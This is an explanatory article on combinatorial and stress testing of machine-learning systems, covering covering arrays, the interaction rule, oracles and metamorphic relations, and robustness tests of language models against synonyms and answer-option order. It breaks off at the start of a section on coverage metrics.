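# Testing machine-learning systems with combinatorial and stress tests: methods, industrial cases and limits

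## What are combinatorial tests and stress tests?

Combinatorial testing and stress testing are two ways of finding failures in a computer system before its users do. In combinatorial testing, a tester picks a small set of test cases that together contain every pair, or every triple, of the conditions the system may meet. In stress testing, a tester deliberately makes conditions difficult, for example with more traffic than the system can carry, broken components or inputs that are hard to handle. Both methods began with ordinary software. Combinatorial testing borrows from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with learning as much as possible from a few trials. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) traces the use of experimental design for choosing a program's inputs back to a 1985 test of compilers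 for the programming language Ada. Testers now also use both methods on machine-learning systems, where often nobody can say in advance what the right output is, a problem that is less common with ordinary software.

### Systems that learn from data

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program. A tax program applies a 20% rate to a certain band of income because a programmer typed in the band and the rate, and a tester can check the output against the tax code. A learned system gets its behaviour from examples instead. Its developers start with a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, then run a training procedure that gradually changes them until the function's outputs fit the examples well. Pedestrian detectors in cars, spam filters and chatbots are built this way.

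Developers mostly turn to training when they cannot write the rules. Nobody can state, pixel by pixel, which photographs contain a pedestrian, or fully describe what makes an answer to a customer's question helpful. So for most learned systems, testers have no document that gives the right output for every input. There are rare exceptions, such as a model that imitates an existing calculation, which a tester can compare with the calculation itself.

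The developers usually have a set of examples with answers that people have supplied. They train the system on most of these examples, hold back the rest, and count how often the trained system gets the held-out examples right. This accuracy is sensible to measure because it estimates how often the system will be right in use, provided that real inputs resemble the held-out ones in kind and frequency.

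An average score weights each condition by its share of the data, so it can hide failures in rare conditions. Suppose a pedestrian detector is tested on 10,000 held-out images, of which 200 show rain at night, and it gets 120 of those 200 wrong and 180 of the other 9,800. Its accuracy is 97% overall but 40% on rainy nights. Splitting the score by one condition at a time helps only a little. If 2,000 of the images show night and 2,000 show rain, with the remaining errors spread evenly, the detector scores about 92% on each group, which gives little hint that its accuracy falls to 40% when the two conditions occur together.

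The average also depends on the system's usage distribution, meaning the inputs it receives in real use and how often it receives each one. If the same detector is moved to a city where a fifth of all driving happens on rainy nights, its accuracy drops to about 87%, though the detector itself hasn't changed. And if the held-out images had included no rainy nights, the score would not have measured its accuracy on them at all. A combinatorial test suite covers such cases because the tester lists the conditions and makes sure that each combination appears, however rare it is in the data.

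### Two meanings of "stress test"

People who work on the same product can mean quite different things by "stress test." An engineer who runs a web service uses the term for testing under heavy traffic and failures. The engineer first runs a load test, sending requests at the rate the service expects. The engineer then exceeds that rate, switches off a server, or slows down a database, and measures response times and the number of unanswered requests. The engineer usually compares the results with a target for response time, called a service-level objective, and hardly considers the quality of the answers.

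In machine learning, a stress test usually means testing a model on difficult inputs, such as blurred photographs, misspelt questions or an accent that was scarce in the training data. Traffic and response time are irrelevant because the test measures only whether the outputs are right.

A service can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. For example, a chatbot may serve ten thousand people at once without delay but misread every question that contains a typing error. The claim that a system passed its stress tests is therefore nearly uninformative unless it specifies which kind. Combinatorial testing can be used for both because it is a method for choosing which conditions to test together, and those conditions can include night, heavy traffic or a failed server.

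### Covering arrays

A factor is a condition that can vary in a test, such as lighting, and its values are the settings it can take, such as day and night. A *t*-way combination is a choice of one value for each of *t* factors, so "night and rain" is a 2-way combination. A covering array is a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor, in which every *t*-way combination appears in at least one row. Testers call *t* the strength of the array.

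The smallest useful example comes from Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A device has three on-off switches, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings. These four tests contain every pair:

| Test | All three switches (0 = off, 1 = on) | Switches 1 and 2 | Switches 1 and 3 | Switches 2 and 3 |
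|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 2 | 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 3 | 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 4 | 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

There are three ways to pick two switches out of three, and each pair of switches has four joint settings (00, 01, 10 and 11), so the tests must cover twelve combinations. Each test covers three, so four tests can cover all twelve only if none is repeated. That happens here, since all four joint settings appear exactly once in each of the last three columns. A covering array only has to contain each combination at least once, and for most problems some repetition is unavoidable.

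Suppose the device fails whenever switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off. Test 3 triggers the failure, which doesn't depend on switch 3. Now suppose the device fails only when all three switches are on. The table doesn't include the setting 1-1-1, so all four tests pass and the fault goes undetected. To be certain of triggering a fault that needs three particular settings, a tester needs an array of strength 3, which for three switches means running all eight possible tests.

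Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests most when a system has many parameters. Kuhn et al. describe a panel with 34 switches, which has about 17 billion possible settings. Thirty-three tests cover every three-way combination, and 85 cover every four-way combination. So few tests are enough because each one sets all 34 switches and therefore covers 5,984 three-way combinations at once.

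### How many tests, and how programs find them

Any *t* factors with *v* values each have *v*^*t* joint settings, and a single test can contain only one of them, so the array needs at least *v*^*t* tests. For pairs of yes/no factors that is 4, and for pairs of ten-valued factors it is 100. When factors have different numbers of values, the minimum is the product of the *t* largest numbers. Czerwonka (2013), in *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, generated 100 pairwise suites for a Windows program that compares files. The program's two largest factors had nine values each, and every suite had 81 tests, the minimum.

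The number of rows needed to cover *k* factors also has an upper limit, roughly *t* · *v*^*t* · log(*vk*), according to Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues (2008) in *Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays*. Because *k* is inside the logarithm and the strength *t* is in the exponent, the limit grows slowly as factors are added but quickly as the strength increases.

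For yes/no factors, the exact minimum number of tests that covers every pair of values is known. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) restates it as the smallest *N* for which the number of factors, *k*, is no larger than the binomial coefficient C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉). Four tests are enough for 3 factors, six for 10, eight for 35 and ten for 126, so the number of tests grows slowly as factors are added. It grows much faster as the combinations to be covered get larger. The NIST guide lists nine display and keyboard options for an Android phone, with three to five values each and 172,800 configurations in all. Covering all pairs of values takes 29 tests, triples 137, four-way combinations 625, five-way 2,532 and six-way 9,168.

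Outside a few special cases nobody has a formula for the minimum, and testers rely on programs that build a good array step by step. Most of these programs are greedy, meaning that they take whichever step looks best at the moment and do not go back on it. The method that Forbes and colleagues refine adds one factor at a time. With two yes/no factors it writes out all four joint settings: 00, 01, 10, 11. Then it adds a column for the third factor, and for each row it keeps the value that brings in more new pairs:

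- Row 00 can take either value, so it takes 0.
- Row 01 would gain one new pair from a 0 and two from a 1, so it takes 1.
- Row 10 takes 1 for the same reason.
- Row 11 takes 0, because a 1 would bring in nothing new.

The result is 000, 011, 101, 110, the array for the three switches.

With a fourth factor, the same method produces six tests, although the five tests 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 contain every pair. After the program fills in the fourth column, two pairs are still missing, and they need opposite values of the new factor, so the program has to add two rows. A different value in the fourth row would have left three pairs missing instead of two, but a single extra row could have covered all three. Forbes and colleagues call filling a new column horizontal growth and adding rows vertical growth. Their refinement lets the program choose which row to fill next as well as which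 value to put there, and it makes the arrays about 5% smaller.

Other generators build one whole row at a time. One of these is PICT, the Microsoft tool that Czerwonka used, which can start from different random seeds. His 100 pairwise suites for a Windows program that sets file attributes ranged from 15 to 18 tests and exercised between 56.5% and 60.1% of the program's decision branches. Every suite contained all the pairs, but the suites differed in which triples and larger combinations they happened to include. One pairwise suite may therefore find a bug that another misses.

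Real systems also have combinations that cannot occur. One of the NIST guide's examples has five factors (operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database) with 72 configurations, and ten tests cover every pair of values. But two of those tests pair Internet Explorer with Mac or Linux, where it does not run. Deleting both would also remove the only test that combines Linux with the newer internet protocol, IPv6. It is better to give the generator the constraint beforehand that the browser must be Firefox if the operating system is not Windows. The generator then excludes the impossible pairs and covers the remaining ones in nine tests.

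A test generator that checks only pairs of values can produce impossible tests. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Linux with Internet Explorer rules out an ordinary local network. This constraint removes 2 of 36 possible tests but no pair, since each pair among the three values can still occur in another test. Constraints also make the smallest pairwise array harder to find. Serra and colleagues point out that for yes/no factors the problem goes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case.

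A covering array contains only the values that testers specify, whichever generator builds it. Many factors, such as the time of day or an amount of money, are continuous, so testers have to divide them into a few classes and pick a representative value from each. The NIST guide gives the example of a cash machine that should allow withdrawals up to and including $300, but whose programmer typed "less than 300". Tests with $200 and $305 both pass. Only a test with exactly $300 shows the mistake, and increasing the strength of the array will not add that value if testers left it out.

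### The interaction rule

A tester who tests only pairs of conditions assumes that few faults need three or more conditions to appear. When NIST began studying this in 1999, nobody had counted how many did. Its researchers went through failure reports and determined how many conditions had to hold at once to cause each failure.

The medical-device data covered 15 years of recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. Kuhn and Reilly read 194 reports that developers of the Mozilla web browser had marked as verified, fixed and critical, and 171 reports on the Apache web server. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) added 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing scientific data. The table shows the share of failures that a given number of factors, or fewer, could trigger.

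| Factors needed, at most | Medical devices (109 recalls) | Browser (194 reports) | Server (171 reports) | NASA database (329 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers drew what they call the interaction rule from these figures: one factor or two factors together cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. Later data fit this rule. *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (Kuhn, 2016) compares ten sets of failure data, and no failure in them needed more than six factors.

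The table is a reason to be wary of pairwise testing as a default. Testing all pairs would have caught nearly every bug in the medical devices but missed three in ten server bugs. For network-security software, the NIST guide reports that only 17% of failures involved a single factor and 62% involved two or fewer. The curves all have a similar shape, but a tester needs to know the curve for the particular product, which is unknown when the product is new.

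These counts are rough. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions involved. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that some server reports listed an entire configuration when perhaps one or two settings mattered, which raises the count, and that some browser reports named a single function that may have set several conditions, which lowers it. A more serious problem is that a bug database contains only the bugs that somebody found. Faults that need eight conditions at once would be the last to be found, so their absence from the database is weak evidence that they do not exist.

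One experiment avoids this problem. NIST had written conformance tests for the Document Object Model, the standard through which programs manipulate the parts of a web page, and the original suite ran every combination of the chosen values in 36,626 tests. Because the full set of failures was known, the researchers could check how many of them covering arrays would have caught. In Kuhn's figures, 702 pairwise tests produced 27 failures, and 1,342 three-way tests produced the same 27. The 1,818 four-way tests, under 5% of the original number, produced all 72, and testing five- or six-way combinations added nothing. That is strong support for the rule. It is also evidence against a suggestion in the 2010 guide that a tester might reasonably stop when raising the strength by one level finds nothing new. Stopping at three-way tests here would have missed 45 of the 72 failures.

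Failures probably follow this pattern partly because of the way people write code. The NIST guide counted the variables in 7,685 branching conditions from aircraft software, the tests that determine what a program does next. About 74% involved a single variable, 94% at most two and 98% at most three. If most decisions in a program depend on one or two variables, most mistakes in those decisions will too. A trained neural network has no such hand-written branches for its decisions, so whether the rule holds for trained models is a separate question. *TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing deep-learning systems, describes the rule as an assumption of combinatorial testing.

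For ordinary software, the rule supports the claim that if no fault in a system needs more than *t* factors, an array of strength *t* triggers every fault, because each fault's combination appears in some row and is enough by itself to cause the failure. Testing would then be as good as exhaustive, with a tiny fraction of the tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo add that the factors must have a small number of separate values, and that the behaviour must not depend on complicated sequences of events. They also acknowledge that nobody can know *t* in advance. They suggest looking at the history of similar products and, if no failure there ever needed more than four factors, testing all five-way combinations. The number of tests may still be large. For a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, they estimate that four-way coverage could take 20,000 tests, against 10^20 for every combination.

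### Knowing that a test has failed

The claim in the last paragraph is only about triggering faults. A person or program, which testers call an oracle, still has to judge whether the output is wrong. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei regard the lack of an oracle as the most glaring practical problem, since even many well-chosen inputs are of little help to a tester who does not know what the correct outputs are.

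The easiest oracle to use checks only whether the program crashes during a test, so it misses every wrong answer that is well formed. A better option is to write checks into the program, for instance that after a withdrawal the new balance equals the old one minus the amount. In a study of smart cards, such checks together with combinatorial tests found 80% to 90% of the errors. The most thorough option, which also takes the most work, is to build a separate mathematical model of the system, from which a tool computes the expected result for each test.

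Every check except the crash check relies on a specification, and most learned systems have none. A pedestrian detector that misses a pedestrian on a rainy night does not crash. It returns an empty list, which is also the correct output for an empty street. A person can tell the two cases apart by looking at the picture, but this labor costs money, and stronger arrays require more of it. Going by the Android figures, one person could judge the 29 outputs of a pairwise suite in a few minutes, while the 9,168 outputs of a six-way suite would take days.

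## How is a combinatorial test suite built for a trained model?

A tester starts a combinatorial suite for a trained model much as for any other program, by listing the factors, choosing their values, ruling out impossible combinations and running a generator to produce the array. The later steps differ because each row only describes a situation. Someone has to find or make real inputs that fit it, decide what counts as a wrong output, and run enough inputs per row to notice a model that fails only some of the time.

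The example in this section is a customer-support assistant for an online shop. It consists of a language model, which is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and a software tool that the model uses to look up orders. Customers write to the assistant, sometimes attach a photograph of a damaged product, and get a written reply.

### Factors, values and exclusions

The list of factors should come from the intended use. A tester who takes it from the shop's past messages will leave out whatever has not happened yet, such as a language that the shop is about to add. In the example the tester settles on six factors:

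- language: English, Spanish, German or Polish
- message length: short, medium or long
- typing errors: none, few or many
- image quality: no image, sharp or blurred
- customer tone: polite, neutral or angry
- order-lookup tool: working or down

Together they allow 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 648 combinations.

The tester divides message length into classes, for instance under 20 words, 20 to 100, and over 100, and does the same for typing errors. As with the cash machine, the classes should cover the system's limits. If the shop's software cuts messages off at 2,000 characters, "long" has to include messages beyond that limit, or the suite will miss any failure the cutoff causes. Tone has no scale, so the tester needs a written description of "angry" that two people would apply in the same way.

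The way a tester splits conditions into factors also determines which combinations the array is guaranteed to cover, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about pictures. If a tester wants to combine six forms of damaged picture (blurred, dark or cropped, each mild or severe) with six forms of damaged text (misspelt, abbreviated or unpunctuated, each mild or severe), one factor for the picture and one for the text give 36 tests, which cover every damaged picture with every damaged text. With separate factors for the kind of damage and its severity, nine tests are enough to cover all pairs. But those nine may leave out a severely blurred picture with severely misspelt text, because that is now a combination of four factors and the array is only guaranteed to cover pairs.

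The next step is to exclude some combinations. If Polish customers could only write by text message, without pictures, the tester would exclude the pairs of Polish with a sharp image and Polish with a blurred image, and so the 108 of the 648 combinations that contain them. Other exclusions limit how many factors may be active at once. *TCARD* (2026) applies such a limit to the prompt, the text of instructions that a language model receives. The prompt has 15 optional components, and exactly three must be active, because too many simultaneous instructions tend to confuse a model. That leaves 455 possible prompts. Each contains three of the 105 pairs of components, so covering every pair at least once takes at least 35 prompts.

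Testers rarely know beforehand all the combinations they need to exclude. Kampel (2025), in *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing*, describes tests of Adobe Analytics, a web-tracking product, with 2,127 input parameters. At first the engineers could not submit the pairwise tests because they broke undocumented constraints. A language model, by contrast, answers an impossible message like any other, so the tester may never notice that the row was pointless.

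In the example nothing is impossible, so there are 134 pairs of values to cover: 48 that join a language to a length, a typing-error level, an image or a tone, 54 between two of those four factors, and 32 that involve the tool. One test contains 15 pairs. Going by that alone, nine tests might do, but the two largest factors, with four and three values, push the minimum up to 12, and 12 are enough:

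| Test | Language | Length | Typing errors | Image | Tone | Order tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | short | none | none | polite | down |
| 2 | English | medium | few | sharp | neutral | working |
| 3 | English | long | many | blurred | angry | working |
| 4 | Spanish | short | few | blurred | polite | working |
| 5 | Spanish | medium | many | none | neutral | down |
| 6 | Spanish | long | none | sharp | angry | working |
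| 7 | German | short | many | sharp | neutral | down |
| 8 | German | medium | none | blurred | angry | working |
| 9 | German | long | few | none | polite | working |
| 10 | Polish | short | few | none | angry | down |
| 11 | Polish | medium | many | sharp | polite | working |
| 12 | Polish | long | none | blurred | neutral | down |

### From a row to real inputs

Test 8 requires a German message of medium length, without typing errors, in an angry tone and with a blurred picture. The tester could look for one among the shop's past messages. Real messages are the best evidence of how the assistant will perform in use, but the rarer the combination, the less likely the shop is to have a message that matches it.

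When no suitable real example is available, testers usually edit an existing one. For example, a tester might take an ordinary German complaint, blur the photograph with image software and have somebody rewrite the text in an angry tone. Alternatively, people or another language model write the messages from scratch. Messages from a single writer tend to be alike, though, so thirty angry messages from one model may all express the same kind of anger.

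Templates give more control. HumanEval is a set of programming exercises for language models, and a model may have seen the solutions during training. *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design* (2024) turns the exercises into templates and uses a combinatorial design to choose how to fill them in. The new exercises must differ enough that a memorised solution hardly helps, but be similar enough in difficulty that scores remain comparable. A template for customer-support messages might be "My [product] arrived [fault] and I would like [remedy]", with each blank adding a factor to the design.

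When the input is a physical scene, the tester can build it in a simulator, as Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) did for self-driving cars in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. Their scenes have discrete settings, such as the colour of another car, and continuous ones. They combine covering arrays with an automatic search through the settings, and suggest choosing the strength *t* so that the tests fit the budget. The tester knows where every simulated object is, so it is fairly easy to decide whether the car did something wrong.

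### Deciding whether an output is wrong

Tuncali and colleagues write their oracle as a formal requirement over time. From each simulated drive, they compute a number that is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much. They then search for drives with a value near zero, which in their set-up means collisions at very low speed, because those show the designers where safe behaviour ends.

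Nobody can write such a formula for a good reply to a customer, but developers' instructions to a model do contain rules that are easy to check. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to extract these rules from a prompt, generate test inputs that might break them, and judge whether the outputs comply. In one example, the prompt requires the model to identify a word's part of speech and return only the tag. GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" before the tag, which breaks the rule and could break the software that reads the answer. The check covers only compliance, so a well-formed but wrong tag passes. For the support assistant, such rules might be to reply in the customer's language and never to promise a refund date.

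A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for two related inputs. For example, if a customer sends a shop's AI assistant the same complaint with more typing errors, the assistant should make the same refund decision. If it grants the refund in one case and refuses it in the other, at least one decision is wrong, and the tester knows this without knowing the shop's refund policy. Testers call a change to the input a perturbation if it should not change the right answer.

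Metamorphic relations also mean that a suite needs much less labelling. Suppose an employee writes down the right decision for 30 customer requests, and the tester then rewrites each request to match each of the suite's 12 rows. This gives 360 messages, and the 30 decisions can be reused as labels for the rows in which the right answer stays the same.

The tester has to check that condition factor by factor. Tool availability fails it because when the order tool is down, the assistant cannot look up a parcel and should say so. Image quality sometimes fails it. A crack in a screen is still visible in a blurred photograph, but a serial number is unreadable, so the assistant should ask for another picture. Typing errors can also fail it, by dropping the "not" from "I did not order this" or changing a digit in the order number. Tone should change the wording of the reply but not the refund. If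 the tester overlooks such cases, the suite reports failures where the assistant behaved correctly.

An assistant can also satisfy the relation while giving wrong answers. One that refuses every refund passes because it makes the same mistake each time. A tester therefore needs some requests with known answers too.

### Why each row needs many inputs

In ordinary software, a row that contains the faulty combination fails, so one run is enough to reveal the fault. With a trained model, a difficult combination usually raises the failure rate from perhaps 2% to 10% or 40%. If the assistant mishandles 10% of the messages that fit a row, a test with one message will miss the problem 90% of the time. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent messages is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. With 30 messages, that chance is about 4% if the failure rate is 10%, and 74% if it is 1%.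 At a 1% failure rate, the tester would need about 300 messages per row to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure.

The failures vary for two reasons. Messages in the same row differ in content, and the assistant may handle a late parcel well but a wrong size badly. Language models also commonly pick their words partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. Sending 30 different messages once each captures both sources of variation, while sending one message 30 times captures only the randomness.

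The tester can also ask for an array in which each pair appears in at least λ rows instead of one. In the example, λ = 2 would take at least 24 rows. An array that covers all triples also repeats each pair. If a generator does this in 60 tests, sending six messages per test produces 360 replies, the same number as sending 30 messages for each of the 12 rows. Every pair then occurs in at least three tests, and so in at least 18 messages, with different values of the other factors. This seems a better use of the 360 replies unless the failure rates are small.

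### Tracing a failure to a combination

Suppose the assistant fails on about 12 of 30 messages in tests 3 and 8, and on one or two in every other test. Tests 3 and 8 share three values: a blurred image, an angry tone and a working tool. Test 4 also has a blurred image and a working tool, and test 6 has an angry tone and a working tool, but neither fails unusually often. That leaves the combination of a blurred image and an angry tone as the possible cause. But no test combines those two with a broken tool, so the failures might depend on all three values. One more test, with a blurred image, an angry tone and the tool switched off, would show whether they do.

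Finding the cause takes longer if only test 5 fails, because nine of its 15 pairs occur in no other test and any of them could be responsible. The usual next step is to rerun the failing messages, changing one factor at a time to a value that causes no trouble elsewhere. If the failure rate drops when the typing errors are removed, typing errors are part of the cause. This takes at most six more tests, but each again needs many messages when the result is a failure rate instead of a clear failure. With 30 messages per test, a difference between 12 failures and two is hard to explain by chance, but a difference between five and two is not.

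### Synonyms as factors

In the assistant example, the array sets the conditions and the text comes from elsewhere. *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (Garn, Kampel and Leithner, 2023) uses the array to generate the text as well. Each word of a question is a factor whose values are the word itself and up to two synonyms from an electronic dictionary. Pronouns, prepositions, numbers and several other classes of word stay as they are. The oracle is the metamorphic relation that synonyms should not change the answer, so the known answer to the original question also holds for the new versions.

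Kampel's dissertation uses the question "can you drink alcohol in public in denmark" as an example. Four of its eight words have three values each, which gives 81 versions. Nine of these cover every pair of synonyms for any two of the four words. One of the nine is "can you booze alcohol in world in kingdom of denmark".

The team applied the method to all 9,427 training questions of BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions with known answers, and got 90,976 sentences. They asked two freely available models, T5 and the first LLaMA, to answer each sentence with yes or no. T5 gave no usable answer to about 96% of the sentences. It was right on 2.8% of the original questions and 2.0% of all the sentences in the test sets. LLaMA was right on 47.5% and 45.8% respectively, about what random guessing would give. Kampel concludes that the experiment cannot show whether the method is suitable for testing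 consistency, because the models are too weak.

Comparing two averages can also hide changes in individual answers. If synonyms turn 500 right answers into wrong ones and 480 wrong answers into right ones, the average hardly moves, even though 980 answers have changed. The team's later dataset, *KomMKonLLM* (2025), uses a better measure, the share of reworded questions that get the same answer as the original. It covers six newer open models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-r1, but its 27 questions are far too few to rank them. According to netidee's *KomMKonLLM Endbericht* (2025), the final report to the programme that funded the work, the software can generate such tests from any yes/no question.

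A more basic weakness is that replacing words with synonyms can change a question's meaning. Kampel's example is "does the world cup final go to penalties". The dictionary treats "world", "cup" and "final" as separate words and gives "existence" for "world" and "punishment" for "penalties", so one resulting question is whether the existence cup final goes to punishment. A model that answers this differently from the original has not made a mistake. Kampel suggests grouping fixed expressions before looking for synonyms, or asking the tested model for synonyms, so that the test at least uses words the model has learned.

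The largest recent experiment on synonyms does not use covering arrays. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each question once with synonyms and once with a different sentence structure, then tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one of their benchmarks, MMLU, which has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and changes of structure lowered it by 1.6 points.

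They take this as evidence that models rely on surface wording, but part of the drop probably comes from damaged questions. In one question about Abraham Maslow, the right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", becomes "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the established name of a theory, so a student who knows the theory well might hesitate too. Other results in the study fit this explanation. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones, as one would expect if the rewriting destroys names that only a knowledgeable model recognises. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, where the team instructed the rewriting model to leave the answer in the text unchanged, the average loss was only about 3.4 points and larger models tended to lose less. Synonym tests therefore remain useful as models improve, but someone has to read a sample of the rewritten questions before trusting the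 score.

### The order of answer options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is a safer perturbation, because the right answer cannot change as long as no option refers to another (as "all of the above" does). Four options have 24 possible orders. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reduced these to six with a sequence covering array, which is a list of orders in which any *t* items occur in every possible relative order. For *t* = 3, the six orders are ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. For example, options A, B and C appear in them as ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB. Six is the minimum, since three items have six possible orders.

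GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model at the time, was tested on eight MMLU subjects. The model saw each question with its answer options in the original order and in the six others, and had to reply with one letter. It failed a question if it picked a different option in any of the six than in the original order, whether or not its original answer was right.

| Subject | Questions | Right in the original order | Answer changed in at least 1 of 6 orders | Answer changed in at least 3 of 6 |
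|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 234 | 88% | 21% | 10% |
| US foreign policy | 100 | 86% | 29% | 13% |
| Geography | 198 | 83% | 30% | 14% |
| Prehistory | 324 | 73% | 45% | 26% |
| Philosophy | 311 | 72% | 50% | 25% |
| Business ethics | 100 | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| Computer science | 98 | 54% | 79% | 51% |
| Algebra | 100 | 21% | 98% | 85% |

Across all subjects, 678 of 1,465 questions (46%) failed. OpenAI's daily request limits allowed the team to also run all 23 alternative orders for only four subjects. In those subjects, the six orders found 78% of the unstable questions in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra.

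The experiment doesn't show how much of this instability comes from the order. The team noticed that the model sometimes answered the same question differently even when the order stayed the same, but they ran no control that repeated the original question unchanged. If replies changed at random 5% of the time and order had no effect, 26% of questions would still fail with six alternative orders, and 69% with 23. The comparison between six orders and 23 has the same problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues themselves suggest a larger λ, so that each arrangement occurs more than once.

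The instability is also highest where accuracy is lowest. In algebra the model was right 21% of the time, less than the 25% expected from blind guessing, and a model that guesses will change its answer often. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a later paper that compares pairs of orders in two small models, supports this explanation. On the questions where the smaller model's preference between its two best options was weakest, 72% of pairs gave different answers, compared with none where it was strongest. After that model was compressed to 4-bit numbers to make it cheaper to run, answers differed in 51% of pairs even on the questions where its preference had been strongest. Testers should therefore test the compressed version if that is the one customers will use.

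A sequence covering array controls the relative order of the options, but a model may instead be biased toward a position, such as the second. Even with the original order included, the seven arrangements never put option A third or option C second. A Latin square is a set of orders that puts every option in every position exactly once, such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, but those four never place C before B before A. The better design depends on which bias the tester suspects.

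*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) used random Latin squares to test ten current decision models. A decision model reads a situation and a list of options, then picks an option in a single step. Developers use it inside larger systems, for example to send a customer's message to the right department or to choose an agent's next tool. The paper compares each model's average accuracy with its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it gets right in every order tested. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, worst-case accuracy was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than average accuracy, depending on the model.

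The loss grows with the number of options. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case when it chose among four customer intents, and 44.2% when it chose among 151. Part of that growth comes from the measure, because Liu and colleagues try as many orders as there are options. With 151 options, the model must answer a question correctly in 151 orders instead of four. Long lists are still a practical problem, since systems with hundreds of tools present them. The effect also accumulates over several steps. On web tasks, the most robust model kept 88.8% of its average success in the worst case at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth, and eight of the ten models kept less than half.

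A few random orders of the options reveal much of the instability in short lists. In tests of another decision model, *Maya a1* (2026) found that two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable questions with three options but only 48% of those with twelve, for which four orders exposed 82%. The twelve-option shares are somewhat too high, because the reference set for those questions contained only six orders.

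Developers can sometimes change a model so that they no longer need to test option order. Liu and colleagues made a model process each option separately and in parallel, so the order of the options does not affect its choice. The change lowered accuracy by 1.1 points when they applied it to an already trained model, but a model they trained with the change lost no accuracy.

### Factors from a generative model

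The factors so far are conditions that a person named, but many relevant differences between pictures have no names, so some testers take their factors from a generative model instead. A common choice is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together on a collection of pictures. One network compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the picture from that list. Given any new list, the second network produces a new picture. The space of all such lists is called the latent space.

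Swaroopa Dola and colleagues built a test generator, CIT4DNN, on this idea in 2024. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) describes CIT4DNN as dividing the latent space into parts and building test sets that contain a wide range of combinations, including rare ones. In a simple version of the procedure, each number in the list is a factor, and the tester cuts its range into, say, four intervals. Each row of a covering array gives one interval for each number. The tester draws a value from each of these intervals, and the second network turns the resulting list into a picture for the model under test. With 20 numbers and four intervals each, there are about a trillion combinations, but a pairwise array needs only a few dozen rows.

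The main advantage is that the pictures look real. Earlier tools changed the pixels of a picture until the tested model made a mistake. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports that three of these tools produced many invalid inputs. Developers then have to sort through the failures by hand, and may give up on the tool.

However, the factors have no plain meaning. A developer cannot tell what to fix from a failure on "third number high, seventh number low", so somebody has to look at the failing pictures and work out what they have in common. The tester cannot list combinations to exclude, because nobody knows which ones correspond to something impossible. The right answer can also be in doubt, since a picture made from unusual numbers may look halfway between a 4 and a 9. Finally, the generator is limited by the pictures it was trained on. If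 those contained no rainy nights, the suite can cover every combination of intervals without including any rainy nights.

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects to CIT4DNN because rare pictures are not necessarily the ones on which a model fails. For the support assistant, a tester could keep the named values "sharp" and "blurred" and use a latent space to generate varied photographs of damaged products for each. The table would stay readable, and each row would have the variety it needs.

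## Can counting combinations show whether data or a network has been tested enough?

A covering array gives a tester new test cases, but many teams start with data they already have, such as last year's customer messages or a public collection of photographs. They want to know which combinations are missing from the data and whether those gaps predict errors. Counting combinations finds the gaps reliably but is a much weaker predictor of errors, whether the tester counts conditions in the data or neurons inside a network.

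### Measuring what a data set contains

Combinatorial coverage is the share of all valid *t*-way combinations that appear at least once in a data set. If *U* is the set of all valid combinations and *D* is the set of those that the data contain, then

coverage = |*D*| / |*U*|

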